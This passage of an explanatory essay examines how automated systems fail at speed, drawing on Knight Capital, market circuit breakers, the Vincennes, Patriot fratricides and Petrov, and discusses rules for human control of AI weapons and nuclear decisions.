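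Knight accumulated about $3.5 billion in shares it had not meant to buy, and sold about $3.15 billion in shares it did not own. On average, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Doing so might have ended the episode within seconds.

Knight's technicians failed to diagnose the fault in the running system within 45 minutes, but they did not need a diagnosis to disconnect it. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without that guidance, they tried to repair the system first, and their mistaken diagnosis made the problem worse.

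### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker in a stock market is a rule that halts trading after a large price move. After the 2010 crash, exchanges introduced one for individual shares, which stopped trading for five minutes if a price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. According to Moise (2023), it halted trading in large companies' shares too often, sometimes because of a single mistaken trade, and trading restarted badly. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) describes its replacement, limit up-limit down, which exchanges began to use in 2013. This rule blocks trades outside a moving price band and halts trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

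A separate breaker for the whole market has existed since 1988. The fall in 2010 was too small to trigger it. Exchanges later lowered its thresholds, so that trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times and closing figures.

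| Date | Trading stopped | Index at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m., one second after the opening | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. On three of the four days the index still closed below the level at which trading had stopped. These lower closes don't mean the halts failed, because halts give people time to think and cannot make bad news better. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also found that returns became steadier and selling pressure eased after the halts. DerivSource reports that the same research found traders holding back just before the halts, although some economists fear that traders rush to sell when a halt is near. Investment Executive reports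 that trading became more expensive after the halts because the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Exchanges and their trade group produced most of it, four halts in ten days are a small sample, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts.

### The Vincennes, the Patriots and Petrov

Soldiers who receive a machine's warning have a harder decision than people running a stock exchange, because either acting or doing nothing may kill people. In three well-known cases, soldiers had between one minute and perhaps 15 minutes to decide.

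| Case | What the machine reported | Time to decide | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanislav Petrov, Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Five US nuclear missiles on their way | Minutes | Reported a false alarm | There was no attack |
| USS Vincennes, Persian Gulf, 3 July 1988 | An aircraft that was climbing | Under four minutes | Took it for a fighter diving at the ship, and fired | 290 people on an Iranian airliner died |
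| Patriot battery, Kuwait, 23 March 2003 | A missile coming towards the battery | About one minute | Accepted the report and fired | Two British airmen in a Tornado jet died |

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. A US Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members told the captain it was descending. The large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to read figures from a small screen and work out whether they were rising. The crew had also linked the airliner to a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft on the ground. Captain Will Rogers would have done better to rely on the Aegis data, but he received it only through his crew.

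In Kuwait the crew relied on Patriot's software, which wrongly classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Patriot crews had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The British inquiry found that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked its usual link to headquarters, which could have given it a wider view of the airspace.

The US Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before a missile could launch. On 2 April another Patriot unit saw what looked like a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a preparation. The crew did not realise that this was the last human step before firing. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing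 a US Navy pilot.

Patriot also engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the war, apparently with success, so always distrusting it would have led to deaths too. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions near about 60 Patriot units, which created millions of opportunities for a friendly aircraft to be misidentified. With two million such opportunities, an error rate of one in a million would still produce two mistakes. Ding attributes both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents to the way contractors developed the software, though better software could still make errors at that rate.

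Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre that received warnings from satellites. He could not launch missiles himself, but his superiors relied on his report. He doubted the alarm because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and because he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars showed nothing, but it was too early for them to detect an incoming missile. He later said he had not been sure. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

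Petrov's scepticism was reasonable as well as lucky. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, that the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, and that the system detects every real attack. The odds that an alarm is false are then

(1/1,000) ÷ (1/100,000) = 100 to 1.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, a warning is as likely to be real as false, even though the machine's reliability has not changed. Warnings are therefore hardest to dismiss in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. This supports Latiff's worry about anxious commanders.

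In each case, a second source of information that did not share the first one's errors could have helped. Petrov could eventually check the satellites against the radars. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, was tracking the same airliner and judged it no threat, but his judgement did not change the decision in time. The battery in Kuwait had lost its connection to other radars. So linking military systems, which Latiff fears, can also help people catch errors if the linked systems observe the world independently.

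### Rules for weapons and for advice

Latiff thinks AI weapons can be useful under proper command and does not want to ban them. He wants strict requirements for their research, development, testing and deployment, written into regulations, contracts and operating rules. He complains that the Department of Defense publishes principles without making them binding. Contractors do most of its research and, in his words, "if it is not in the contract, words are meaningless." He considers European rules imperfect but at least specific and enforceable.

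The department's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive exempts from review certain operator-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Aegis and Patriot. Reichberg calls the review stringent and thinks Latiff gives the department too little credit. Latiff replies that acknowledging a problem is different from doing something about it.

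The Knight Capital case suggests that binding rules would help only if someone checked what they achieved. An SEC rule required brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, and in March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate about the company's compliance. Staff had listed the controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the system that sent the orders malfunctioned. A weapons contractor could meet a badly written testing requirement in the same way.

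Reichberg shares Latiff's doubts about a ban but wants arms control to cover decision support and command systems as well as weapons. International talks in Geneva have focused on machines that choose their own targets, but he argues that software that only advises people can be just as dangerous when they have little time. The Vincennes is good evidence for this, since a person made the decision and the danger came from how information reached him. Reichberg also hopes states will keep computers out of some command functions altogether, especially in nuclear forces.

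Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can establish what software an officer consulted. Reichberg supports a more modest step, from Mitt Regan and Jovana Davidovic, in which states would publish their criteria for testing AI weapons. The aim would be to reassure rivals that they could test equally carefully without falling behind. This would reduce one incentive to cut testing short, though rivals would still have to believe that the state followed its criteria.

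### Human control of nuclear launches

Perrow would abandon nuclear weapons, but the governments that have them have begun to agree on who may fire them. In November 2024, the US president, Joe Biden, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, made a non-binding agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, welcomed the agreement in a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, but argued that it does not address the harder problem.

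A president who alone can order a nuclear launch still relies on other people and machines to report what is happening. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many ordinary sensors, intelligence networks and weapons also feed information into nuclear decisions. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports for some unrelated purpose, and the summary might later influence an assessment that reaches the president. The people in the room might not know that AI had played a part. Shanahan also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially when stressed and short of time.

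An early draft of a US declaration on military AI called for human control over actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have covered the warning and intelligence systems that worry Shanahan, which a rule about launches does not cover. The final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Petrov knew that the alarm came from the satellites and that the radars had not confirmed it. If software had combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, like the threat analysis that Assaad and Williams imagined, he would still have been in charge but would have had less reason to doubt the assessment. Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI (models that produce text or images) in assessments that support nuclear planning. He also wants governments to trace how AI used elsewhere could affect nuclear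 decisions. With disclosure, leaders would know when to ask questions, but in a crisis they might not have time to get answers.

He accepts some uses of AI, because it could improve early warning, help to verify arms control agreements and make warheads safer. When he wrote, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He is concerned about its indirect influence, which he regards as all but certain.

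### The price of slack

Delays that give people time to intervene can put a system at a disadvantage even when nothing goes wrong. Maas observed that in trading and combat, whoever reacts first gains an advantage, so each competitor has a reason to remove delays, although all of them might be safer if everyone kept them. An exchange can solve this problem by halting trading for everyone at once, but opposing armed forces have no shared authority that can do the same. An enemy who knows when a system pauses can also attack during the pause.

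Acting quickly can also do more harm than waiting. Yueshen estimates that the seller of the 75,000 contracts in 2010 lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by trading while the markets were disconnected. A slower sale might have avoided much of this loss, but the company could not have known that at 2.32 p.m. In war, waiting can be the worse mistake, as it would have been for crews facing real Iraqi missiles in 2003. Regan and Davidovic, whom Reichberg quotes, warn that rivalry between states could intensify if they believe machine speed gives a decisive advantage. Each side would then have a reason to make decisions faster, whether or not the advantage was real.

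A pause also needs a safe state, as an automatic safety monitor does. A stock exchange can close for 15 minutes, and its customers will still own their shares when it reopens. Knight could have disconnected its servers and then dealt with its unwanted positions. A Patriot crew has no such safe state when a missile is approaching, so its commanders have to build in a safety margin beforehand, for example by restoring the link to other radars before the battery goes on duty.

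Nuclear forces can have a kind of safe state if enough of them would survive an attack. A government with missile submarines that an enemy cannot find doesn't have to decide within minutes of a warning, because it could still retaliate after checking whether the warning was true. Shanahan fears that AI could make submarines and mobile launchers much easier to track. A government that expected to lose them would be under pressure to fire first, even if its own command system contained no AI.
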